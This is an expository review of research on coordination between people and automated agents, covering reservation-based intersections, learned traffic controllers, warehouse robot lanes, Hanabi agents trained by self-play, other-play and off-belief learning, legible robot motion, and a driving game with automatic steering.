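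In the simplest case, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side road. In each of two consecutive six-second periods, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side road. Each side-road car uses as much of the crossing's capacity as three main-road cars. A light that favours the main road lets all twelve of its cars through without waiting, while the four side-road cars wait 12 seconds each, for a total of 48 seconds. First come, first served shares the crossing evenly, but twelve of the sixteen cars wait, for a total of 96 seconds. The fairer rule therefore doubles the total delay without shortening the longest wait, which is 12 seconds under both schemes.

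Reservations can also break up groups of cars. Well-timed lights can carry six cars through two crossings without stopping while two cars on a side road wait 6 seconds each. But if the side-road cars have a long, clear approach, they can reserve the second crossing before the group is close enough to request it. The six cars are then delayed 6 seconds each, and the total delay rises from 12 seconds to 36.

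Drivers' choice of route can do more damage. In the third example, 1,800 cars an hour reach a fork where the main road takes 80 seconds and a short cut takes 60. A light at the far end holds short-cut drivers for nearly 30 seconds on average, so everyone uses the main road and traffic flows freely. Reservations remove that wait. Everyone now prefers the short cut, which can carry only 1,200 cars an hour, so a queue before the fork grows by 600 cars an hour. Drivers who reach the fork still find the short cut faster, so the queue does not clear on its own. To prevent this, the manager would have to delay or charge short-cut drivers even when nobody was coming the other way.

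Levin and colleagues then simulated three parts of Austin, Texas, using the regional planning authority's traffic data.

| Network | Share of predicted demand | Minutes per car, conventional control | Minutes per car, reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th Street, where two main roads meet | 100% | 26.4 (lights) | 32.5 |
| I-35, a motorway with slip roads | 70% | 5.4 (ordinary merging) | 15.6 |
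| Downtown grid | 100% | 15.5 (lights and merging) | 7.5 |

At Lamar and 38th Street, reservations worked better than traffic signals when demand was low, but worse from 85 per cent of demand upwards. On the motorway, most of the extra delay fell on cars trying to join it, and Levin and colleagues could not fully explain why. Reservations halved travel time downtown, where most roads are similar in size and drivers can avoid a busy junction.

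The scheme that lost in the first two rows was a simple rule that ignores how much delay each car imposes on others, so those results don't count against optimised coordination. Because a reservation manager can imitate any traffic light, a well-designed scheme never has to do worse than one. The traffic lights that won at Lamar and 38th Street also suggest that a good deal of optimisation can go into a very simple signal. Engineers optimise the timing of the lights in advance, and drivers and pedestrians see only red and green.

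No single type of intersection control is best everywhere, so *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* searches for the mix of reservation crossings and traffic lights that minimises total travel time in a large city.

### Adding human drivers

Human drivers cannot send requests by radio, so at a crossing that runs purely on reservations they would always face a red light. Dresner and Stone therefore designed a hybrid. A green light lets any car go, as it does today, and an automated car facing a red light may also cross if it has reserved tiles that no car with a green light could need. Human drivers follow the same rule as before, but they can no longer assume that a car facing a red light will stop.

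The gain from the hybrid depends heavily on the share of human drivers. When whole directions get a green light in turn, much of the crossing is off limits to automated cars, and average delays fall only modestly as the human share drops from 100 per cent to 50 and then 10. Below 10 per cent, the manager can give a green light to one lane at a time, which frees most of the tiles, and average delays fall sharply. With 5 per cent human drivers, however, those drivers wait longer than they would at an ordinary light, except when traffic is heavy. An average over all cars would not show this loss. Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to everyone else far outweighs it.

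More recent studies train cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that score higher. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) simulates 18 intersections in Colorado Springs without traffic lights. Each automated car within 30 metres of an intersection chooses whether to stop or go. Its score rises when its own queue clears, and falls when queues are uneven or when it goes while cars on conflicting paths are about to enter. A hand-written safety rule overrides any decision to go that could cause a collision.

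Human-driven cars averaged a wait of 7.09 seconds at fixed traffic lights. With 40 per cent automated cars under learned control, the average was 5.69 seconds, and with 90 per cent it was 3.71. When a coordinator also steered automated cars towards roads that had too few of them, the wait at 90 per cent fell to 3.34 seconds, but at 40 per cent it rose slightly, to 5.85. The other results improved less steadily:

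| Share of automated cars | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest period in which waits on one approach averaged over a minute | 243 s | 255 s | 229 s | 196 s | 192 s | 140 s |
| "Go" decisions that the safety rule overrode | 15.7% | 20.7% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 7.3% | 2.9% |

The comparison with traffic lights favours the learned controller because the fixed lights were badly suited to the traffic. At least one approach had average waits of over a minute throughout the 500 seconds of measurement. Better timing might have closed part of the gap. Islam and Li also tested an earlier learned controller whose score did not account for uneven queues. Depending on the share of automated cars, it neglected some approach for between 270 and 437 seconds at a stretch. The rules of a four-way stop give everyone a turn, but the designers of a learned controller have to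 include turn-taking in its score.

Learned control helps at 40 per cent, whereas the reservation hybrid needs there to be very few human drivers. One reason is that an automated car at the front of a lane controls when everyone behind it can move. The human drivers don't need to understand its decisions, only to follow the car ahead as they normally would.

Other studies give less consistent results. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the capacity of a shared stretch of road rose consistently with the share of vehicles with learned controllers, but that improvements were limited as long as people drove some of the cars. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) tested shares of automated cars from 0 to 100 per cent and found almost no change in throughput, which stayed between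 55.6 and 56.5 vehicles a minute. Delay was lowest at 20 per cent, and the controller's own score was worst at 40 per cent, though scores varied very widely between runs. The same paper describes separate scenarios in which 42 vehicles got through at shares of 40 to 50 per cent and 87 at 60 to 80 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant average. A city could not safely assume from this evidence that every additional automated car will bring a benefit.

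Any improvement in safety also depends on the conditions. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied how many of 14 crossings were controlled by robot vehicles instead of traffic lights. There were generally fewer collisions when robot vehicles controlled more crossings, when traffic was lighter, and when there were fewer left turns.

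### One-way lanes in warehouses

A company can keep people off a warehouse floor and coordinate its robots however it likes, so warehouses are a good place to test whether simple conventions are useful when only machines have to follow them. Each robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches the last one, and researchers measure throughput, the number of destinations the robots together reach per time step.

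In crisscross, the standard hand-drawn convention, traffic runs one way along even rows and columns and the opposite way along odd ones. In *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish strict lanes, which forbid wrong-way travel, from soft lanes, which only penalise it in the planner's calculations. They cite earlier work in which crisscross lanes made the planning software faster but did not always raise throughput. Their method searches for the best penalty for every move and every wait. It tries several sets of penalties in simulation, keeps those with the highest throughput, generates similar ones and repeats. The resulting penalties outperformed both hand-drawn lanes and planning with no guidance, and they improved three kinds of planner.

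In a later paper, *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs*, Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) measure what one-way lanes contribute. They had the search choose edge directions as well as weights. Their warehouse map has 400 robots on a grid of 33 by 36 cells, so it is far more crowded than the grids in the theorems.

| Guidance on the warehouse map | Destinations reached per time step |
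|---|---|
| Optimised directions and costs, with some lanes left two-way | 4.42 |
| Optimised one-way directions only | 4.07 |
| Optimised directions only, with two-way lanes allowed | 3.93 |

On every map tested with this planner, at least one optimised scheme beat both crisscross lanes and unguided planning. The one-way layout needed about 13 per cent less computing time than the best scheme.

How much lanes help depends on how far ahead the planner searches. The planner in the table is itself rule-based. Each robot takes its highest-ranked step, and a fixed priority rule resolves conflicts. The robots often meet head-on, and one then has to turn round and take a detour. One-way lanes prevent these meetings. A planner that searches several steps ahead for collision-free paths avoids many of them anyway, so it gains less from lanes. On a floor without shelves, optimised costs without one-way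 lanes did best for both kinds of planner.

The warehouse figures also suggest roughly how much throughput is lost when the rules are simple enough for people to read, although neither paper discusses this. Crisscross can be explained in one sentence, whereas an optimised layout for this map consists of 1,563 separate choices of direction, which nobody could memorise. The company could still paint those arrows on the floor for a visiting technician to follow, but painting the movement costs would not help, because a high cost makes a move less likely without ruling it out. Keeping only the arrows reduces throughput from 4.42 to 4.07, or by about 8 per cent, on one map with one planner. Painted arrows would be no use under the method in *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024), because it keeps changing the guidance in response to live traffic.

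### People and failures outside the model

The human drivers in these simulations follow formulas. Islam and Li use a standard car-following model, which sets a driver's speed according to the vehicle in front, and Dresner and Stone's human drivers keep a two-second distance and obey the lights. Neither kind of driver predicts what another car will do, so the misunderstandings between people and machines on which the threshold model depends never occur. A real driver who sees a car run a red light a metre or two ahead might brake, swerve or follow it.

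Failures appear in a simulation only if someone programs them in, so Dresner and Stone made one car stop dead in the intersection. Automated cars in their system ignore their own sensors while they cross, because the planned near misses would look like imminent crashes. If the intersection manager did nothing, an average of 91 cars crashed within a minute on six-lane approaches. The average fell to 3.2 if the manager immediately stopped granting reservations, and to 1.8 if it also sent an emergency message that every car received. These low figures assume that the manager learns of the crash at once. With a five-second delay, the message helped about as little as if no car had received it.

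Dresner and Stone calculated that their system would be safer overall if crashes became 70 per cent rarer, assuming that a crash today involves only one car. They thought such a reduction likely because a 2002 government report attributed more than 95 per cent of accidents to driver error. But they tested only a single broken car under a manager that works perfectly. A fault in the manager's software could affect every car at the crossing, and the simulation does not show how often that would happen.

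Simulations also cannot measure whether people would accept the scheme. Levin and colleagues consider first come, first served a good candidate for wide acceptance because it is inherently fair, and *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) notes that it needs very little information. Some of the more efficient alternatives are auctions in which drivers in a hurry can bid for priority. Voters might not let a city sell priority this way, and *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines the legal and ethical questions that such auctions raise.

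## Experiments in which people team up with rule-based and learned partners

Simulated drivers never misinterpret what a car is doing, so researchers need real people to measure the effects of misunderstandings. Many of their experiments use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50, which has five colours and ranks from 1 to 5. The players try to build one pile per colour in ascending order, and each card they place earns a point, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Players may not communicate in any other way. The team loses one of its three lives whenever someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends when all three are gone.

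The game isolates conventions because hints are scarce and their literal content is rarely enough to act on. Suppose a player learns from a hint that one of her cards is green. If she and her partner name a colour only when the card can be played at once, she also knows to play it. Partners with different conventions cannot discuss the mismatch, so it soon affects their score.

### Signals that only copies understand

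Developers often train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent learns from a vast number of games with copies of itself. This rewards any hint that both copies interpret the same way, even if its agreed meaning has nothing to do with its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a red hint that means "play the second card".

Suppose the partner's first card is a red 3, its second is a blue 2, and the blue pile needs a 2. Under the private code, the partner responds to a red hint by playing the blue 2 without having learned its colour or rank. Learning both would normally take two hints. A human partner who took the same hint literally would learn that her first card is red, and might well play it. If the red pile is still empty, the team loses a life and one of its only two red 3s.

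Separately trained agents misread one another just as badly. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that used one colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". In the paper's tests, 12 agents trained by the same self-play method averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 2.52 when paired with one another (cross-play). *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported scores barely above zero for pairings of this kind.

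### Training agents to play with strangers

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in 2020 as a remedy for choices that have no basis except prior agreement. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point with copies of themselves. But strangers who choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They do best to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one both can single out. They earn 0.1 points less than if they had matched on one of the nine, but they can coordinate with anyone who reasons the same way.

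The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, like the nine levers. Other-play shuffles the colour names separately for each player during training, so a code that depends on a specific colour, such as red, stops working. Adding other-play to the paper's strongest self-play method raised the average cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07 and left the score with copies almost unchanged, at about 24.1.

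Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training, so its score with other agents was a poor guide to its score with people.

Shuffling the colours does not remove every private code. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", and this code works the same when the colours are renamed.

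In off-belief learning, the agent chooses each move assuming that all past moves came from a fixed starting policy and that all future moves will be good ones. If the starting policy is random, the agent can't infer any hidden message from its partner's past choices and can rely only on what the hints literally revealed. It still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to use them well.

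Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point for the pair. Bob can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain them half a point.

Self-play agents use the light as a code, but "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others. Agents paired with copies of themselves earn 10 points, while agents from different runs gain 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise, for an average of about 0. An off-belief Bob interprets the light as if Alice had acted at random, so he learns nothing about the animal from it. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points even when the two agents come from different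 runs. If a share s of Alice's partners come from other runs, the light code earns 10(1 − s) points on average, so it beats removing the barrier only when s is less than half.

Developers can repeat the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, so it expects its partner to share useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it. Levels 3 and 4 add further steps. The table gives average Hanabi scores from the 2021 paper. The scores in the last column come from games with a program trained to imitate people's moves in about 241,000 online games.

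| Training method | With copies | With separately trained agents | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (an older network design) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The best self-play agents in the same paper averaged 24.27 points when playing with copies of themselves. Agents that played purely literally, without any conventions, scored about 3.4 points (14 per cent) lower, while level 4 agents scored less than 0.2 points lower. In this game, conventions that build on the literal meaning of hints can therefore provide almost all the benefit of using conventions.

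Hu and colleagues also proved that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given starting policy and level of randomness in the agent's choices. Two companies that used it separately with the same settings should therefore get compatible agents, apart from small training errors. The resulting policy is still not a public rule, because it is a neural network, which a card player cannot memorise.

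The proof also requires players to move one at a time. If two approaching drivers choose a side of the road simultaneously, off-belief learning may settle on left in one training run and right in another. Designers can avoid this by treating one driver as choosing first, but the order they pick can change the result, so they would still have to agree on an order.

### How people rated their partners

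Early evidence favoured rule-based agents. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 adults played three games with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions, and three with a learned agent trained by other-play, without knowing which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player.

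Some people preferred SmartBot despite doing much worse with it. Three players reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points in total with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. A participant whose hints had no effect complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Experienced players were the most critical of the other-play agent, while novices rated it and SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which is difficult when a partner's moves fit no familiar pattern. However, the experiment compared only one rule-based agent with one learned agent. SmartBot was both hand-written and built on human conventions, so the results could not show which of these features people liked.

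A larger experiment helped to separate them. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had a wide range of agents play 125 games with each possible partner, then chose eight agents that differed as much as possible. These included SmartBot, an other-play agent, off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4, and one that moved at random. Each of 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which kinds they were. The analysis left out each participant's first game with each agent. Participants rated each partner on statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions" and "The bot is predictable", and the researchers added six of these ratings together to get a teamwork score.

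SmartBot averaged about 23.3 points when playing with copies of itself, and the level 4 off-belief agent averaged about 24.2. The off-belief agents also received some of the highest teamwork ratings, and Siu and colleagues conclude that developers can train agents that people prefer to rule-based ones. People's dislike of the learned partner in 2021 therefore did not extend to all learned partners.

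Participants in 2025 rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly, whereas those in 2021 strongly preferred SmartBot. Differences in expertise may explain this. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants counted as experts, and the experts were the ones who disliked the other-play agent. The 2025 participants came mostly from a general pool of research volunteers.

People's scores with a partner only weakly predicted how they rated it, even though they earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. With the random agent excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of agent did not correlate significantly with its ratings. The best predictor in the study, a measure of how closely one player's move depends on the other's previous move, had a correlation of 0.33 with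 ratings, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Moves that look irrational

The researchers also gave players a button for reporting a questionable move. Some of the reported moves were plainly bad, whatever the partner's strategy. In 43 per cent of reports about played cards, the agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. In 13 per cent of reports about discards, it had enough information to tell that the card was playable. Both mistakes were rare when the agents played with one another.

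Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers an agent's teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. That estimate extends beyond most of the data, because apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5 per cent of its moves. Within that range, the same slope gives a drop of at most 4 or 5 points. The agents also differed in many other ways, so the mistake may not have caused the whole drop. The other mistake, playing a known unplayable card, was no longer linked to ratings once the random agent was left out, although the button reports show that players noticed it.

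The evidence suggests that people can welcome a learned partner as readily as a hand-written one if its moves make sense at face value. Off-belief training encourages such moves because a hint must be useful for what it literally reveals before it can take on a further meaning. The evidence therefore favours the compromise of allowing agents to be complex inside as long as their behaviour is easy to understand, and gives little support to requiring people to write the agents' rules by hand.

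Developers can also combine the two approaches. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, which averaged 16.5 points with people, about 4 more than the off-belief entry. It chooses moves using a weighted sum of 12 hand-picked factors, such as the chance of playing a card successfully or of singling out a playable card for the partner. Training set the weights, first to imitate 376 of Kantack's own decisions and then to score well with that imitation as a partner. Someone could read the factors and weights to find out why the agent made a move, although a player would have little time to do so during a game.

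### Conventions that people can look up

People also use signals that don't make sense when taken literally. Fukushima and Puphal found that players on the website hanab.live sometimes give a hint about one card to get their partner to play another, much like the private red signal. When people played a card after such a colour hint, the play failed about 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. For the most advanced off-belief agent in the study, the difference was about 14 percentage points. That agent still scored an average of 24.16 points a game, compared with 18.52 for the human players.

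A newcomer could not guess what such a hint means, but she could look it up in the conventions that the players' community publishes. An arbitrary signal can therefore work with strangers if they have access to those conventions.

The benchmark in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents fit in with this community. Its organisers trained stand-ins for human players on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the site, all of which followed the community's published conventions. They trained a network to copy the players' moves, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. Entrants receive only 3,079 of the games to learn from, and their agents play 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train on them. The organisers tested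 several existing methods, including off-belief learning and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that current methods have significant difficulty playing in a way that suits people.

The stand-ins make tests cheap and repeatable, but they reproduce only what people do in the game. A stand-in cannot report that it distrusts its partner, or give up in frustration as one of the 2021 players did. Good results with stand-ins would show only that an agent coordinates well with players who have studied one family of conventions.

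### How far ratings can be trusted

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents questionnaires for comparing human and machine partners. In one of its studies, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. They rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent.

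These figures give only limited support to hand-written rules because the learned agent was of an older type. It had learned the game by playing with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner usually do badly with anyone else. Its low rating is therefore weak evidence about methods designed for play with strangers. The students also found out whether each partner was a person or a machine before they filled in the questionnaire, so attitudes to machines may explain part of the small difference between the person and the rule-based agent.

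Such attitudes may affect performance as well as ratings. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled a teammate presented as an AI. These teams did worse overall than teams presented as all human, though not significantly worse on easy tasks. If people work less well with a partner because they believe it is a machine, making its behaviour clearer may not fully solve the problem.

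The Hanabi experiments were also short. Participants played only a few games with each partner, and in the 2021 experiment their scores rose during the session. Someone who worked with the same odd but capable partner for months might learn its habits and come to value it. The stakes were also low, since players who misread a hint lose some points and perhaps a few dollars. People who could be injured by a partner's mistake might care more about results than these players did, or they might insist more firmly on understanding its moves.

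### When an update makes the team worse

People who learn a partner's habits can lose the benefit when the developer changes those habits. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor knows that she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy to 98 per cent but introduces errors for elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

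In an online game that tested the idea, players inspected boxes on an assembly line. For each box, a player could accept the AI's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the answer computed reliably and earn nothing. Players could not learn to judge the boxes themselves, but they could learn when the AI made mistakes, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Teams did better when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced new ones, they did worse than teams whose AI had not improved.

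A calculation with the game's payoffs shows how large the effect can be. Before the update, a player who knows the AI's pattern of errors accepts the 80 correct verdicts in every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose the updated AI makes 15 errors, all on boxes it used to get right. A player who keeps her old habits still accepts 80 verdicts, but 15 of them are now wrong, and she earns 20 cents. Once she learns the new pattern, she earns $3.40. Every 100 boxes she inspects before adjusting therefore cost her $3.00 compared with the old AI, and she needs 1,500 boxes afterwards to earn it back. An incompatible update can be worth making if the new behaviour will last a long time, but frequent updates may leave people permanently worse off.

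Ordinary training does not prevent this problem. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The second version was clearly better overall, yet it was right on only 40 per cent of the cases that the first had got right. Their remedy adds a penalty during training for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

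A larger λ preserves more of what users have learned. In the researchers' tests, developers could make an update noticeably more compatible with almost no loss of accuracy, but making it highly compatible reduced accuracy more. The researchers also suggest explaining to users how the model has changed. This would be easier for a published rule with a change log than for a retrained network.

In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailoring updates to individual users improved the trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely from person to person. Such tailoring is possible for a prediction system used by one doctor, but not for a car that meets many different pedestrians.

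## Experiments on how people respond to predictable machines

Hanabi players can read a partner only through hints and card plays, but someone who works beside a robot arm or drives towards another car has to read movement, often within a second or two. Experiments with moving machines therefore test more directly whether legible and predictable behaviour helps people to coordinate. Experiments in which people's interests conflict also show that others can take advantage of predictable behaviour. Hanabi can't show this because partners share one score.

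### Reaching for a cup

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), had 18 people fill tea orders together with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant collected the ingredients for that colour. To start early, she had to work out which cup the arm was heading for before it arrived. Each participant did the task once with each of three kinds of movement:

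- Functional movement reaches the cup without hitting anything. The planning software tries random arm positions, links the safe ones until they form a path, and then removes some of the detours. The arm may still twist and turn on the way.
- Predictable movement takes the direct, efficient path.
- Legible movement swings wide early on, away from the cups that the arm is not going to pick up.

All the movements took the same amount of time and differed only in shape. The researchers measured coordination time, which runs from the start of the robot's movement until the participant names the right cup or reaches for the right ingredients. The main test was the third order, where the possible cups stood close together.

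Legible movement cut coordination time by 33 per cent compared with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants coordinated faster with it. Coordination was slowest by a wide margin with functional movement. The reduction from legible movement was smaller when measured over the whole order, because some participants who had guessed correctly looked back at the arm to check. Fifteen participants still finished sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Twelve of the 18 liked legible movement best.

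The advantage of legible over predictable movement disappeared when the cups were far apart, because the direct path then made the goal obvious. Functional movement did poorly partly because the researchers generated several random paths and used the least legible one, so the result reflects a bad case of such movement rather than a typical one.

One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order each time and then coordinated almost immediately, even though the arm was moving erratically. A person who knows the schedule has little need to read the movement, so a published rule and legible movement can partly replace each other.

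The participants' ratings are less reliable than their times. Their ratings of how predictable a movement was and how easy it was to work with had a correlation of 0.91. Some described the wide swing as "direct" and the direct path as "inefficient". Dragan and colleagues then showed videos to 16 other people who did not have to guess the goal. These people chose the direct path as the one they had expected about 70 per cent of the time. When people rate a machine's predictability in surveys, they may therefore be rating how easy it is to work with.

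Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, restricted how far a legible path, one exaggerated to show the robot's goal, could stray from the expected path. Observers recognised the goal more easily when the robot stayed within this limit, but became confused and less confident about what it was doing when it went further.

### Clear signals and the time they take

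Legible movement can also help machines infer one another's goals. In the foraging simulations by Faria and colleagues, a follower program on the larger grids identified the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner when its leader moved legibly. In a chase simulated in the same paper, two hunters had to surround seven prey one after another. On a 10 by 10 grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps to catch them all, compared with about 113 for teams whose leader took the most efficient route. On 15 by 15 and 20 by 20 grids, the two kinds of team took equally long.

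Faria and colleagues suggest that on a large grid, a leader who takes time to signal also gives opponents time to organise. The prey in their study moved as far from the hunters as possible and did not try to work out which prey was the target, so signalling probably disadvantaged the hunters only through the time lost on indirect routes. Opponents who could read the signals might have gained more.

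People who cannot talk to each other adopt simple conventions without being told to. In *Communication and action predictability* (Woźniak and Knoblich, 2022), pairs tried to choose the same option from rock, paper and scissors. In each trial, the computer randomly blocked one option for each player, so nobody could choose rock every time. Twenty pairs could not communicate and learned only whether they had succeeded. They made their choices more predictable than when they competed, favoured rock, and matched more often.

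Players who cannot tell each other their options do best by following a short rule, such as "rock if you can, otherwise paper". Both can choose rock in 4/9 of trials, and neither can in 1/9, when both choose paper. The rule therefore succeeds about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Players who could share their options could match every time, because two players with two options each out of three always have one in common. Conversation can therefore raise the success rate by up to 44 percentage points. When Woźniak and Knoblich let pairs talk freely, the players no longer tried to be predictable.

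Predictability therefore matters most to people who have no other channel, such as the pedestrian at the radio-run crossing.

### A game of chicken with robot cars

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which 150 pairs of people played it online with small physical robot cars. The cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane model road. Each driver watched through a camera on the car and played ten rounds with the same partner. The faster a driver reached the other end, the more she earned, up to $1.50 a round, and after 30 seconds she earned nothing. A car that left the road lost 75 per cent of its speed.

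A clear run adds b to a driver's payoff, swerving by hand subtracts c, and swerving automatically when both cars go straight subtracts c*. The table shows each driver's payoff using invented values, with b = 10 and c = 4. It sets c* at 3 for automatic steering alone and at 5 when the car also brakes automatically, because braking takes extra time.

| You | Other driver | Manual driving | Automatic steering | Automatic braking and steering |
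|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Goes straight | 0 (crash) | 7 | 5 |
| Go straight | Swerves | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swerve | Goes straight | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Swerve | Swerves | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under manual driving, a driver should swerve if she expects her partner to go straight, and go straight if she expects her partner to swerve. Over many rounds, the pair does best by taking turns, which gives each driver an average of 8.

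Automatic steering prevents the head-on crash, so a driver now does better by going straight whatever the other driver does. If the other goes straight, the driver gets 7 for going straight and 6 for swerving. If the other swerves, the driver gets 10 for going straight and 6 for swerving. Shirado and colleagues therefore say that automatic steering turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player does better by acting selfishly even though both would gain from cooperating. Drivers who both go straight get 7 each, but they could average 8 by taking turns to swerve.

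The game is only loosely a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, two selfish players do worse than two cooperative ones in a single round, but here two drivers who go straight get 7 and two who swerve get 6. The pair earns more by taking turns than by relying on the aid only if c*, the cost of automatic swerving, is more than half of c.

### What happened to turn-taking

The main experiment compared manual driving with automatic braking, automatic steering and both together. The researchers told players which system they and their partners had. In half the pairs, players could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Each cell in the table summarises 15 pairs.

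| | Manual | Automatic braking | Automatic steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that were part of turn-taking, no messages | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Rounds that were part of turn-taking, with messages | 24.7% | 32.0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| How often players with messaging sent at least one message | 42.3% | 27.7% | 15.3% | 17.7% |

To take turns, one driver had to move aside early enough for the other to benefit, and the other had to return the favour in the next round. Slow driving helped with the first step, and messages helped with the second. With automatic steering, drivers approached each other faster, so even when one swerved early, it was often too late for the other to benefit. They also sent fewer messages, and often passed each other before a message could arrive.

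The aid made crashes significantly rarer than under manual driving without messages, where they ended 10.7 per cent of rounds. Drivers also reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned about 12 cents more per round. They earned more than even the manual drivers who took turns. Because the automatic swerve cost them little, these players seem to have had little to gain from reciprocity.

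With messaging, players earned an average of 55.8 cents a round under manual driving and 65.4 cents with automatic steering. Shirado and colleagues treat the difference, 14.7 per cent of the higher figure, as the cost of keeping the opportunity to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the systems at random, so no player chose to give up money for that opportunity. The evidence that people value reciprocity comes from the questionnaire, in which players were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of what they earned. Higher earnings did not make players more satisfied with their partners.

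The researchers also rated how each person weighed her own interest against her partner's, based on how far she drove on and off the road. By this measure, players acted purely in their own interest 13.6 per cent of the time under manual driving and 79.3 per cent with automatic steering. A considerate driver may also see no point in swerving when the car will do it for her, so the change need not mean that players had become more selfish.

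Changed payoffs do not explain everything, however. With braking and steering together, c* was greater than c, so the game was still chicken and turn-taking would have given the highest payoffs. Yet players rarely took turns, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a machine prevents the crash, people stop seeing it as a problem they have to solve together.

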